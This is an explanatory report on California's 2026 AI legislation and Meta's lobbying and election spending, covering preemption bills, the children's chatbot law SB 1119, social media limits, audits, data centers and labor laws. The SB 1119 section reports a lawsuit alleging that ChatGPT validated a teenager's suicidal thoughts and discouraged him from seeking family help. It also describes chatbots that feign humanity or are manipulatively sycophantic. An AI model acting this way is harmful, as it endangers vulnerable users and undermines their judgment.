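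In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had made the same point about Trump's order. Congress clearly has that power, so its bills are the more serious threat to California's laws.

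### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute overrides California's AI laws. The leading proposal to do so comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their first draft, in June 2026, would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years. Critics thought it blocked too many. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its "sweeping preemption."

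In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as one of the bill's targets, along with similar laws in New York and Illinois. The bill would preserve state laws that protect minors, general laws, and rules for businesses that use AI.

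The bill would give companies a single but demanding set of rules. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and a similar definition of catastrophic risk, but it brings back annual audits, which California dropped along with SB 1047. The largest developers would also have to give licensed outside experts ongoing access to their safety records. The commerce secretary could order a company to stop developing or using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Meta would almost certainly qualify once it trained a model above the computing threshold.

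Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the federal system of outside assessments would take years to set up. The preemption would also be permanent, unlike in the June draft. These objections are strong because developers could be freed from some state duties before the federal replacements were working.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan published a revised summary that calls for "floor preemption," under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. If that version passed, SB 53 might survive wherever it was more protective than federal law, and California could add to it. Companies would get much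 less of the uniformity they wanted from Washington.

### The argument over fifty sets of rules

The industry's main complaint is that companies offer the same AI model nationwide but could face different requirements in each state. In his order, which the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes, Trump warns of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and says that startups would suffer most. A company can't easily train a separate model for California, so the strictest large state may in practice set the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Supporters of federal rules add that weapons and cyberattacks are national concerns, and that the patchwork could slow American companies in competing with China.

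States answer that Congress has had years to write a national standard and hasn't, and that overriding their laws before it does would leave no standard at all. They also see value in having more than one enforcer. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) accepted that point when it defended the June draft, which let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure."

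The concern about burdening startups is weak for SB 53. The law applies only to companies that use an enormous amount of computing power, and its full duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. State laws on frontier models resemble each other, so a company that complies with California's already meets much of what New York's requires. The concern is stronger for chatbots, because SB 243 has no minimum company size and gives small companies the same duties as Meta.

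Rules for children differ more from state to state, partly because of Meta. While it warned about a patchwork of state AI rules, it supported laws in states such as Utah that make app stores get a parent's consent, which California's AB 1043 does not require. A federal law on frontier models wouldn't resolve those differences. The FRONTIER Act leaves the protection of minors to the states, and Trump's order directed his advisers to do the same in the legislation they drafted. Even if Congress replaced SB 53, California could still regulate how Meta treats teenagers on its apps and chatbots.

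## The bills of the 2026 session and what became of them

When Politico reported Meta's $65 million in February 2026, nobody could yet list all the rules the company was up against, because lawmakers could still introduce bills until late that month. CalMatters (2026) counted more than 50 AI bills, but its count went back to December 2024, so some had already become law or failed. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, was promising two dozen AI bills for the year, according to Politico's *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026). Tech lobbyists were complaining about the number and reach of Sacramento's bills.

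Most of those lobbyists thought they could rely on Newsom to veto bills, or at least to make a deal. His record in 2024 and 2025 supported that view, but he signed much more in his last year. Lawmakers sent him 1,160 bills on all subjects in the final months of the session, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026). By the September 30 deadline, he had approved the main AI bills in almost every area.

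| Subject | Main bills | What Newsom did |
|---|---|---|
| Children's use of chatbots and social media | SB 1119, AB 1709 | Signed both on September 10, in a package of 13 |
| Independent audits of AI systems | SB 813, AB 1405 | Signed both on September 9 |
| Data centers | AB 2383, AB 2469, AB 2619, SB 886, SB 887, SB 1168 | Signed a package of seven on September 21 |
| Automated decisions, layoffs and surveillance at work | SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331, AB 1883 | Signed all four on September 30, but vetoed two union-backed bills on health care |
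| AI-generated content and people's likenesses | Several bills | Signed them on September 30 |

The two children's bills mattered most to Meta because they affect the design of Instagram and of the company's AI characters. The chatbot bill began with a proposed ballot measure.

### The children's AI safety initiatives

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. In November, Jim Steyer, the founder of the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, filed a ballot initiative to revive the vetoed protections. Californians can pass a law directly by popular vote if its supporters collect enough signatures to put it on the ballot. The Legislature generally can't change such a law unless the initiative allows it, so a company that dislikes the wording has a strong reason to bargain before the vote.

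OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, responded with a competing initiative. In January 2026 the two sides agreed on a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have set comprehensive rules for chatbots.

Several other child safety groups signed an open letter objecting that the measure would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. Early emails inviting groups to support it had not mentioned OpenAI's involvement. The critics wanted the rules to go through the normal legislative process, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Common Sense Media met with them in February, and the two partners then halted the initiative.

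OpenAI moved its campaign to the Capitol. It pledged $10 million to a political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, and was still its only funder in April. When the coalition asked child safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities in March, some again didn't know how deeply OpenAI was involved. At least two withdrew after they found out.

The initiative never reached voters, but lawmakers built two bills on its framework. SB 1119 was by Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat who had written SB 243, and AB 2023 was by Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. OpenAI had therefore helped shape the framework for the bill that would regulate it, which may be one reason it later supported the result.

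### One bill from committee to signature

SB 1119 became known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family.

The version the Assembly privacy committee heard on July 1 required companies to assess the risks that their companion chatbots posed to children, reduce those risks and publish a child safety policy. An independent auditor would check compliance every year. By default, a child could spend at most one hour on a single conversation and two hours a day in total, and the chatbot could not carry information from one conversation to the next. Only a parent could change these settings.

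The bill also required companies to take measures to keep a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, claiming to be human or conscious, or discouraging a child from taking breaks. It covered flattery too, calling it "excessively sycophantic" when it was likely to undermine the user's judgment.

Meta already did some of this. In October 2025 it had announced parental controls for its AI characters, including summaries of chats and daily time limits. SB 1119's advertising rules were harder for Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from ads. They barred companies from selling data about a child or using it to target ads. Companies could still show children ads related to the subject of a chat if they labeled them, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*.

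Industry groups usually do much of their work in the policy committees, which have few members and where a bill's author often accepts amendments to win votes. SB 1119 and AB 2023 cleared several committees in April, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* lists opponents including the California Chamber of Commerce, Meta's trade group CCIA, and the Children's Advocacy Institute, which by July was offering its support if lawmakers made the bill stronger. Padilla accepted some small amendments, including one on advertising, and the Senate passed the bill 39 to 0.

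In the Assembly, SB 1119 came before a privacy committee chaired by Bauer-Kahan, who had written the vetoed AB 1064. The committee had already passed her AB 2023 by 13 votes to 2. A coalition of trade associations led by the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 "unless amended," a common position for groups that expect a bill to pass and want to negotiate its terms. The coalition called the bill's duties too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that startups would bear disproportionate costs.

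That last objection has some merit. The law's definition of an operator excludes colleges and employers that offer chatbots only to their own students or staff, but the July version did not exclude small companies.

**Appropriations.** Bills that would cost the state a significant amount must also pass an appropriations committee. SB 1119 needed money because the attorney general would have to write audit rules, collect incident reports and give researchers access to data. In August, each house's appropriations committee decides hundreds of expensive bills at a single hearing. It can hold a bill there without a recorded vote, so lobbyists can stop a popular bill without any member having to oppose it publicly.

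Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, was also an author of SB 1119 by the end of the session, alongside Padilla and Bauer-Kahan. Two of the bill's three authors therefore chaired the Assembly committees best placed to stop it, so its opponents had a worse chance than opponents of most technology bills.

Lawmakers amended SB 1119 again on Friday, August 28, three days before the session closed. California's constitution requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before the vote, so Friday was effectively the last chance to change it. The amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue AI companies, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Politico report.

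The July version of the bill let a child who suffered actual harm sue over any violation. The final bill, as described in the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, let families sue over violations of the rules on crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful outputs. They apparently could not sue over a missing audit or risk assessment, or over violations of the advertising rules, which matter a great deal to Meta.

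The duty to alert parents also narrowed. The July version required a company to alert a parent with a linked account within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of any of several harms, including severe emotional harm. The final bill required notice only if there was a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the company knew that the child had harmed themselves. Some of these changes may predate the Friday amendments.

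That same Friday, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. Politico reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to reach Newsom that week to influence the chatbot legislation. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and there is no public evidence that Altman's effort led to any particular amendment. Wicks said the bill's authors had "held the line on the essential safeguards" during months of negotiation.

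The Assembly passed the bill on Monday by 64 votes to 4, with no vote recorded for the other 12 seats. Not voting is easier for a member to justify to both sides than voting against the bill.

Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 and could have vetoed SB 1119 too. But he had promised in his veto message to help develop a new bill in 2026, and SB 1119 avoided the standard he had rejected. It holds companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures to prevent certain harms, whereas AB 1064 judged a chatbot by what it might foreseeably do. This gives companies less reason to shut out minors altogether.

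Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10. The law kept the audits, the default time limits and the right to sue over the most serious failures. Industry pressure had helped keep a similar bill from becoming law in 2025, but in 2026 it could at most have limited the new law's enforcement.

### Social media for users under 16

AB 1709 was a more direct threat to Instagram. The bill would originally have barred anyone under 16 from having an account on a platform that relied heavily on "addictive feeds," which select posts using information about the user. Australia had introduced a similar age limit at the end of 2025. Josh Lowenthal, the Long Beach Democrat who wrote the bill, had warned in February that the technology industry's election money could reshape the Legislature within three years.

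According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), 63 percent of American teenagers use Instagram, and 55 percent use it every day. Under the June version of the bill, a platform that let in a child under 16 would have faced a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per child for negligence and $50,000 for a knowing violation. If a company knew about 10,000 underage accounts, they could have cost it up to $500 million. Only the attorney general and local prosecutors could have enforced the bill.

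The Assembly passed the bill 76 to 0 in May, the Citrus Heights Sentinel reported. Supporters included the American Academy of Pediatrics, the California Police Chiefs Association and Common Sense Media. Opponents were an unusual mix of technology trade groups, privacy advocates, and organizations for young and LGBTQ people. Some of those groups worried that teenagers would lose access to support they couldn't find at home.

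Before the Judiciary hearing on June 30, Lowenthal agreed to amendments that would let children under 16 keep using parts of the platforms. The final law targets features rather than accounts. A platform must either stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or bar those users, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

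Civil liberties groups disagreed about whether the amendments to AB 1709 made a real change. EPIC (2026), which had worked with lawmakers on the amendments, praised the Legislature for regulating design instead of banning minors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026) that the amended bill was still a ban and still threatened free speech and privacy. It considered the definition of an addictive feature so broad that few social media services would fall outside it.

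The June version defined such features to include any that learn from a user's behavior in order to prolong use, which describes much of how Instagram and TikTok work. EPIC is right that a company can comply and still admit teenagers, for example by showing them only posts from people they follow. But if companies decide that a separate version for teenagers is not worth building, the result will be the ban that EFF predicted.

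The Senate passed AB 1709 by 39 votes to 0 on August 31, according to Common Sense Media (2026), which had become a co-sponsor. By then, Meta had less reason to fight the bill. In late August, the company agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by US states that features of its products harm children. The settlement also included changes similar to those in the bill, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). Meta would have to make many of those changes with or without the law, which would apply similar limits to competitors such as TikTok and YouTube.

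The settlement, which came out of lawsuits, cost Meta about 277 times what it had put into its state election committees. A friendlier Legislature can protect a company from new laws, but it does little to stop attorneys general from suing under existing ones.

Newsom signed AB 1709 with SB 1119. Another law in the 13-bill package makes companies liable if they fail to protect a child from harm, according to CalMatters' summary of the session. Penalties under the package can reach $1 million per child. At the signing, Newsom said "parents can't compete" with the engineering and algorithms behind the apps.

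Both SB 1119 and AB 1709 rely on the age signals that apps will receive under AB 1043, a law Meta supported. Those signals will help determine when Meta must apply the strictest rules.

### Audits of AI systems

SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, does not require outside audits. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that could eventually make such audits practical.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, creates a new kind of organization to assess the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which organizations have the expertise and methods to qualify, and must set the criteria by January 1, 2028. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their conduct, according to the reporter Richard Ramos. The auditors must be independent of the companies they examine.

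*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country. But the two laws appear to establish who may audit an AI system and how, without requiring every developer to hire an auditor. That makes them much milder than the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. SB 1119 does require audits, but only for companion chatbots, and it leaves the audit rules to the attorney general.

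The audit laws change little for Meta in the short run. Their greater effect is to remove a practical objection to stricter laws later. Opponents of mandatory audits can currently argue that there are no recognized auditors or agreed standards, but California plans to have both by 2028. Congress could block some stricter state laws by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding their own audit duties for catastrophic risk.

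Nine days later, Newsom went further without the Legislature by ordering state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He had vetoed SB 1047 almost two years earlier. His successor will decide what to do with most of what the agencies produce.

### Data centers

Data centers affect voters more immediately than frontier models do, because voters can see the buildings and the electricity bills. By September, communities across California were moving to ban or pause new data centers, according to *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026).

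In 2025 lawmakers introduced four bills on data centers, and only two reached Newsom. He signed one that let the state study whether data centers raise other customers' electricity prices. He vetoed the other, which would have made operators disclose their water use, according to the real estate news service Bisnow.

Lawmakers returned in 2026 with a larger package. The bills that passed at the end of August included:

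- **Water:** AB 2469 requires developers to disclose how much water a new data center is expected to use. AB 2619 covers regular reporting by existing ones.
- **Environmental review:** SB 887 brings data centers under the state's environmental review law.
- **Electricity costs:** SB 886 and AB 2383 concern energy and what other customers pay for it. SB 1168, by McNerney, is meant to protect households from higher rates caused by data centers.

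Assemblymember Diane Papan, who wrote the water legislation, defended it by saying, "You cannot manage what you cannot measure" (Liou, 2026, *Bay Area lawmakers push data center transparency, send bills to Newsom*). Bauer-Kahan wrote a bill on disclosing energy use. SB 1168 will require the state's utility regulator to examine data centers' demand for power (KTVU, *California lawmakers pass slew of data center bills*).

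Technology and business groups argued that the package unfairly singled out data centers and would discourage companies from building in California (Miller, 2026, *Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor*). Their first point is partly right, since other industries also use a great deal of water and power. But a single large data center can force a utility to build new lines and equipment, and electricity rates are commonly set so that the customer who causes such an expense pays for it.

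KALW's *Bills to regulate data farms approved before legislative session ends* (2026) reported that Amazon was among the companies that had fought such measures. The environmental review bill also lets developers get permits faster for projects that meet its environmental standards. Technology companies had lobbied to shape about half a dozen of the data center bills, according to Johnson and Kimelman. Meta had just expanded its own policy statement to call for support for its physical infrastructure.

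Newsom signed all seven bills on September 21. CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) described this as a pivot from his earlier vetoes in the face of a growing public backlash. He had rejected water-use disclosure less than a year earlier. The change in public opinion probably influenced him more than any new argument about water.

### The unions' bills

By September, the unions' main list was down to nine AI bills, well short of the two dozen Gonzalez had promised in February. The sponsors included the labor federation, the Teamsters, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the California Nurses Association. Union leaders had told Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president in 2028, a threat the technology companies could not easily match. Newsom signed seven of the nine, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*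 (Johnson, 2026).

SB 947 bars employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or fire someone. Newsom had vetoed a similar ban in SB 7 the year before, partly over that bill's notice requirement. His office's summary of the new law mentions human review but no general duty to give notice. SB 947 seems to keep the part of SB 7 that he could accept.

SB 951 requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, a relocation or a termination, but it does not stop them from replacing workers with software. Its effect will depend largely on when a company has to admit that AI was the cause, since managers can usually point to falling sales or a reorganization as well. If employers report honestly, the state will also gain evidence about AI and jobs that it now lacks.

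AB 1331, by Sade Elhawary, and AB 1883, by Isaac Bryan, deal with surveillance at work. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) highlights a ban on surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms.

These four laws affect Meta mainly as an employer, as they do any large company. They may affect its suppliers more, including companies that sell software to score workers. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with a system designed to rate her empathy. She called the new laws "a big win" but was unhappy about the vetoes.

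Newsom vetoed two bills that unions wanted for health care workers, but he signed separate protections that let doctors and other licensed providers use their own judgment when AI is part of a patient's care. Developers of tools that help make medical decisions must also take reasonable steps to reduce known bias. Gonzalez welcomed the four laws her federation had backed, but said unions still had work to do, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare."

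### Likenesses, labels and copyright

Actors and other performers wanted protection from digital copies of themselves. On September 30, Newsom signed changes to the state's civil and criminal laws on impersonation and the use of a person's likeness, which now cover deepfakes more clearly. Other laws he signed that day forbid removing digital watermarks and strengthen the California AI Transparency Act, which is meant to help people recognize AI-generated material. Meta has an interest in these rules because it makes image generators and owns apps where people share AI-generated images.

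These laws deal with what AI systems produce. Whether developers may train models on books, songs and photographs without the owners' permission depends largely on federal copyright law. California's main law on the subject is still AB 2013, passed in 2024, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. States have much less room to decide what developers owe for using that data than to require its disclosure.

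### What is likely to come back in 2027

The two health care bills that Newsom vetoed are the most likely to return, because the unions have called health care unfinished business and nearly everything else on their list has passed. The bills will go to a new governor, who has made no decision on them and may want labor's support.

The fight over SB 1119 could also reopen. In July, groups including Encode and Children Now urged lawmakers to strengthen the bill, but the final version gave families fewer grounds to sue. If the first audits or lawsuits show that companies can violate important rules without much risk, those groups will have a strong case for widening the right to sue. The industry may ask for exceptions for small companies.

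AB 1709 may be challenged in court. EFF has already argued that it violates the First Amendment, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, sued over SB 976, California's earlier law on children's social media feeds. If AB 1709 survives, the attorney general and a new advisory commission will have to work out which features it covers, and lawmakers may be asked to settle what their regulations leave unclear.

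For frontier models, the most likely next step is a bill requiring developers to use the auditors the state is about to approve. Newsom's September order lets supporters also work through state agencies, but his successor could drop the order, while repealing a law would take another vote of the Legislature. Such a bill would revive the central dispute over SB 1047 before lawmakers whom technology companies had spent heavily to help elect.

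## How Meta's money reached lawmakers and voters

Meta spent nearly $30 million on California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters, although the state held no regular legislative elections that year. Most of the money went to two committees that would use it in 2026. The rest went toward influencing people already in office, through lobbyists, campaign donations and gifts to causes officials chose.

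| Channel in 2025 | Sum | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own committee | $20 million | The Meta California committee |
| Shared committee | $5 million | California Leads |
| Lobbying | At least $4.6 million | People who argued Meta's case in Sacramento |
| Behested payments | $1,245,000 | Charities and other nonprofits |
| Party donation | $150,000 | California Democratic Party |
| Campaign donations | At most $118,000 | 20 sitting legislators |

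These items add up to about $31.1 million. Without the behested payments they come to $29.9 million, so CalMatters probably left those out of its total. Meta accounted for roughly three-quarters of the $39 million that major AI and cryptocurrency companies put into state politics that year.

### Lobbyists, parties and sitting legislators

Meta spent $4.6 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying there in 2010. The money went to people who argue its case to legislators, their staff and state agencies. It comes to about $38,000 for each of the state's 120 legislators, though some of the work would have been with regulators. Meta could donate at most $5,900 to each legislator for an election.

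Among the large AI companies, only Google came close, with more than $3.5 million. Anthropic spent a little over $200,000 and OpenAI about $155,000. Meta's total was a record only for Meta, since Google had spent $10 million in 2024, when it was fighting both AI rules and a bill to fund journalism. Fossil fuel companies spent almost $34 million on lobbying the state in 2025.

Meta and Google have also hired people who served in former Governor Jerry Brown's cabinet and in the state Senate, according to *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’*. That inside experience is useful when a bill is likely to pass and a company's best hope is to change its wording, as happened with SB 1119.

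Meta made its donations to the Democratic Party and the 20 legislators in August 2025, the month it announced its California committee. The Legislature was then in the last weeks of its session, with SB 53, SB 243 and AB 1064 still undecided. The legislators who received money came from both parties and made up a sixth of the Legislature.

A donor can give a party no more than $49,000 a year to pass on to candidates, so at least $101,000 of Meta's party donation must have gone to the party's other activities.

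### Gifts at an official's request

A behested payment is a donation that a company makes to a charity or public project because an elected official asked for it. The official gets no money but can take credit for the gift, and the company gains some goodwill. California does not limit these payments, but an official must report them once a donor has given $5,000 or more in a year at that official's request.

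Meta made 34 behested payments in 2025, averaging about $36,600, at the request of Newsom and legislators of both parties in both houses. Google made only one, for $10,000, at the request of Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase gave $95,000 at the request of five legislators.

Newsom's spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, told CalMatters that these contributions were transparent and "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making." The disclosure reports show who requested the payments and who made them, but not whether the payments influenced state decisions. A donation that helps a food bank may also make an official more willing to take the donor's call.

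### The $50 million for Capitol Mall

Meta's largest gift in Sacramento came just before Politico reported the $65 million, and neither that figure nor the 2025 total includes it. In *Governor Newsom, Sacramento State, and Meta advance major redevelopment in downtown Sacramento* (2026), dated January 29, the governor's office announced $50 million from Meta to help turn three state office buildings near the Capitol into a university district. Fortune (2026) dates the announcement to January 28, and the university's president spoke at a news conference on Capitol Mall on January 30, according to GovTech's *Sacramento State’s Downtown Campus Plan Moves Forward With Meta Funding* (2026).

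Accounts of what the money pays for also differ. Fortune presented it as a pledge from Mark Zuckerberg to Sacramento State University for science laboratories and an AI center. According to the governor's release, Meta's money will help pay for planning approvals, the removal of hazardous materials and the demolition of the three buildings, two of which belong to the state's employment department.

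Meta was paying to prepare the site before the university had decided what to build there. The AI center was one of several ideas for the cleared land, along with student housing, a music venue, a boutique hotel and a new School of Public Affairs. The university was still working on its master plan, and the project had yet to go through environmental review.

The project would rid the state of unused buildings that cost money to keep, and Newsom could cite it as progress on his 2019 order to reuse surplus state property for housing. Two Sacramento legislators, Senator Angelique Ashby and Assemblymember Maggy Krell, welcomed the project in the same release. If it goes ahead as proposed, Meta will also have helped create a school for future public officials a short walk from the Capitol.

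According to the release, the state's Department of General Services and the university "secured" the money, but it doesn't identify who first asked for it. If Newsom did, the gift was a behested payment about 40 times as large as all of Meta's behested payments in 2025 combined. The gift was also two and a half times what Meta deposited in its California committee. Newsom went on to sign the two children's bills that mattered most to Meta that September, although a gift of this size would normally win a company friends in state government.

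### What the Meta California committee spent in 2026

Not counting the $3 million it refunded in August, the Meta California committee had roughly $16.7 million for the 2026 elections.

About $1.2 million of Meta's money went toward helping Xavier Becerra become governor, roughly 30 times what the company could have donated to his campaign directly. Becerra had much bigger backers, though. FPPC's *Top Contributor Lists* (2026) shows $14 million in large contributions to a single committee supporting him, sponsored by labor and community health organizations. Meta backed the same candidate for governor as some of the unions whose candidates it spent against in other races.

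Meta's committee gave another $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond measure for veterans' and affordable housing. Donations to ballot measure campaigns have no limit. Meta's committee was the sixth-largest contributor to the main committee supporting the measure. Airbnb and two carpenters' union committees gave $1 million each, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave $500,000 each.

No committee against Proposition 1 raised the $1 million needed to appear on the FPPC's list. The donation seems unlikely to have been a response to AI regulation, the stated reason for Meta's committee. It put the company in a coalition with unions and housing groups, which may have been its purpose. Meta's committee does not appear among the leading contributors for or against Proposition 40, the proposed tax on billionaires that drew most of the large contributions from technology investors.

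Meta's money also helped several candidates for the Legislature. Scott Sakakihara, a Union City councilmember and former executive at the data company Palantir, had outside backing from Meta and Uber in Senate District 10, according to *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics* (Hase, 2026). Annalisa Perea of Fresno also had support from a Meta-funded committee, according to a photo caption in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026). Meta was also one of the main sources of the outside spending that helped Mark Pulido in Assembly District 67.

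Those descriptions could refer to either Meta's own committee or California Leads, since Meta funds both. The difference affects the totals, because Meta's money for California Leads came out of a separate deposit and was mixed with Google's.

Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative races, by Wolffe's count. California Leads spent $17 million of that, and Grow California, a committee without Meta money, spent $24 million. That leaves about $9 million for everyone else, including Meta's own committee, Airbnb and Uber. Unless the real total was well above $50 million, Meta's committee spent less than $9 million on these races and probably did not use all the money it had left. Its reports to the Secretary of State itemize its payments.

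### California Leads

Meta and Google founded California Leads with $5 million each in 2025. SV Angel, the investment firm of Ron Conway, a Democratic donor and Newsom ally, added $100,000. The committee works only on legislative races. It had more than $9.5 million left at the end of 2025, so nearly all of its campaigning took place in 2026.

Political consultants run it, including Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Newsom. They say the companies take no part in picking candidates or shaping strategy. This is the main difference from Meta's own committee, where a Meta vice president directs the spending.

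Outsiders can't check whether the companies follow that rule, because campaign reports show payments but not conversations. Even if the companies do follow it, the consultants know which industry pays for their work and roughly what it wants from Sacramento. After the November election, Click told Wolffe that the committee was not "taking our foot off the gas for 2028." It will need more money for that, and a donor who dislikes its choices can stop giving. Meta therefore has considerable influence over whether the committee survives, even if the rule keeps it out of day-to-day decisions.

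The arrangement has advantages for Meta. Consultants who work full time in California politics probably know the state's districts better than a company's policy staff does. A candidate may also find it easier to accept help from a committee with a neutral name than from one that includes "(Meta)" in its name.

California Leads raised $10.1 million from its three founding donors but spent $17 million, so it must have raised at least $6.9 million more. In November 2026 the FPPC still listed Meta and Google as its top two donors. The additional money therefore came from those two companies, from donors who each gave less than they did, or from both. Meta's confirmed contribution is $5 million, but if it supplied about half of the whole budget, as it did at the start, it paid for about $8.5 million of the spending.

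By the summer, California Leads had spent more than a fifth of its $17 million budget on helping three Assembly candidates. It spent more than $1.66 million for Andrae Gonzales, a Bakersfield city councilmember, more than $1.25 million for Pulido, and more than $820,000 for David Penaloza of Santa Ana, according to Firstenberg (2026), in *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*.

California Leads spent the money independently, so the candidates could not legally decide how to use it. Firstenberg, who writes for the Phoenix Project, a group that tracks and criticizes money in Bay Area politics, describes the sums as donations to the candidates' campaigns, but they were too large to be, because the limit for such a donation was $5,900.

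Most of California Leads' money went to moderate Democrats running against more progressive ones, but it also backed some Republicans, including state Senator Tony Strickland and Assemblymember Greg Wallis.

### The money behind "Focused on Affordability"

California Leads also gave money to other committees, which makes Meta's role harder for voters to see. For example, one of the committees supporting Penaloza in Assembly District 68, which includes Santa Ana, was "Focused on Affordability." Its full name also mentioned a fight for lower prices and described it as a coalition of employers and of insurance, energy, education and health care providers.

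The name lists five kinds of backers, and technology companies are not among them. Yet the committee's third-largest contributor was California Leads. The FPPC names all four of its large contributors, which gave about $1.15 million in total, and the top donors to each of them:

| Contributor | Amount | Top donors to that contributor |
|---|---|---|
| JOBSPAC, a committee of the California Chamber of Commerce | $525,000 | Edison International and PG&E, which own electric utilities |
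| Keeping Californians Working | $445,950 | A charter school committee and an insurance industry committee |
| California Leads | $100,000 | Meta and Google |
| California Medical Association's expenditure committee | $75,000 | Meta and the Permanente Medical Group |

Meta is a top donor to two of the four. The second is surprising because the California Medical Association represents doctors. Being listed as a top donor does not mean that Meta chose Penaloza or supplied all of the $75,000. The association's committee spends on candidates that doctors favor, and it also gave $100,000, alongside a teachers' union, to a committee supporting Sara Deen in Assembly District 66.

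Meta had a small part in Focused on Affordability, a campaign for lower prices. California Leads and the medical association's committee together supplied 15 percent of the money, and some of that came from Google, doctors' groups and other donors. Utilities, insurers and other businesses had a much larger role.

California's Disclose Act, in force since 2018, requires an advertisement from an independent committee to name the committee and its top three contributors of $50,000 or more. A short television advertisement must show this text for at least five seconds and also say that no candidate authorized the advertisement.

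Based on the contributions on the FPPC's November list, an advertisement from Focused on Affordability would have named JOBSPAC, Keeping Californians Working and California Leads. It would not have named the medical association's committee, which ranked fourth, or Meta or Google. To find out who was behind California Leads, a voter would have had to remember the name and look it up.

The law generally attributes a contribution to the original donor rather than an intermediary when the donor earmarks it for a particular candidate or committee. But companies that let consultants choose the candidates have not earmarked their money. The rule that keeps Meta and Google out of California Leads' decisions also helps keep their names off advertisements by committees that California Leads contributes to.

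Voters get more information when the committee that Meta funds buys the advertisement itself:

| Committee that pays for the advertisement | Does the disclosure name Meta? |
|---|---|
| Meta California committee | Yes, both in the committee's name and as its funder |
| California Leads | Yes, as a top contributor, together with Google |
| Focused on Affordability | No, it names California Leads |

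In Penaloza's case, most of California Leads' help probably fell under the clearer rule, because the more than $820,000 that Firstenberg reports is about eight times what California Leads gave to Focused on Affordability.

The FPPC's own list also names the top donors behind each contributor, which helps readers trace the money further. In the 90 days before an election, the agency tries to update the list within one business day of new information. But the list covers only committees formed mainly to support or oppose a particular candidate or ballot measure. Because California Leads and the Meta California committee are active in many contests, they have no entries of their own. They appear only as contributors to other committees, so most of their spending is missing from the page where a curious voter would probably start.

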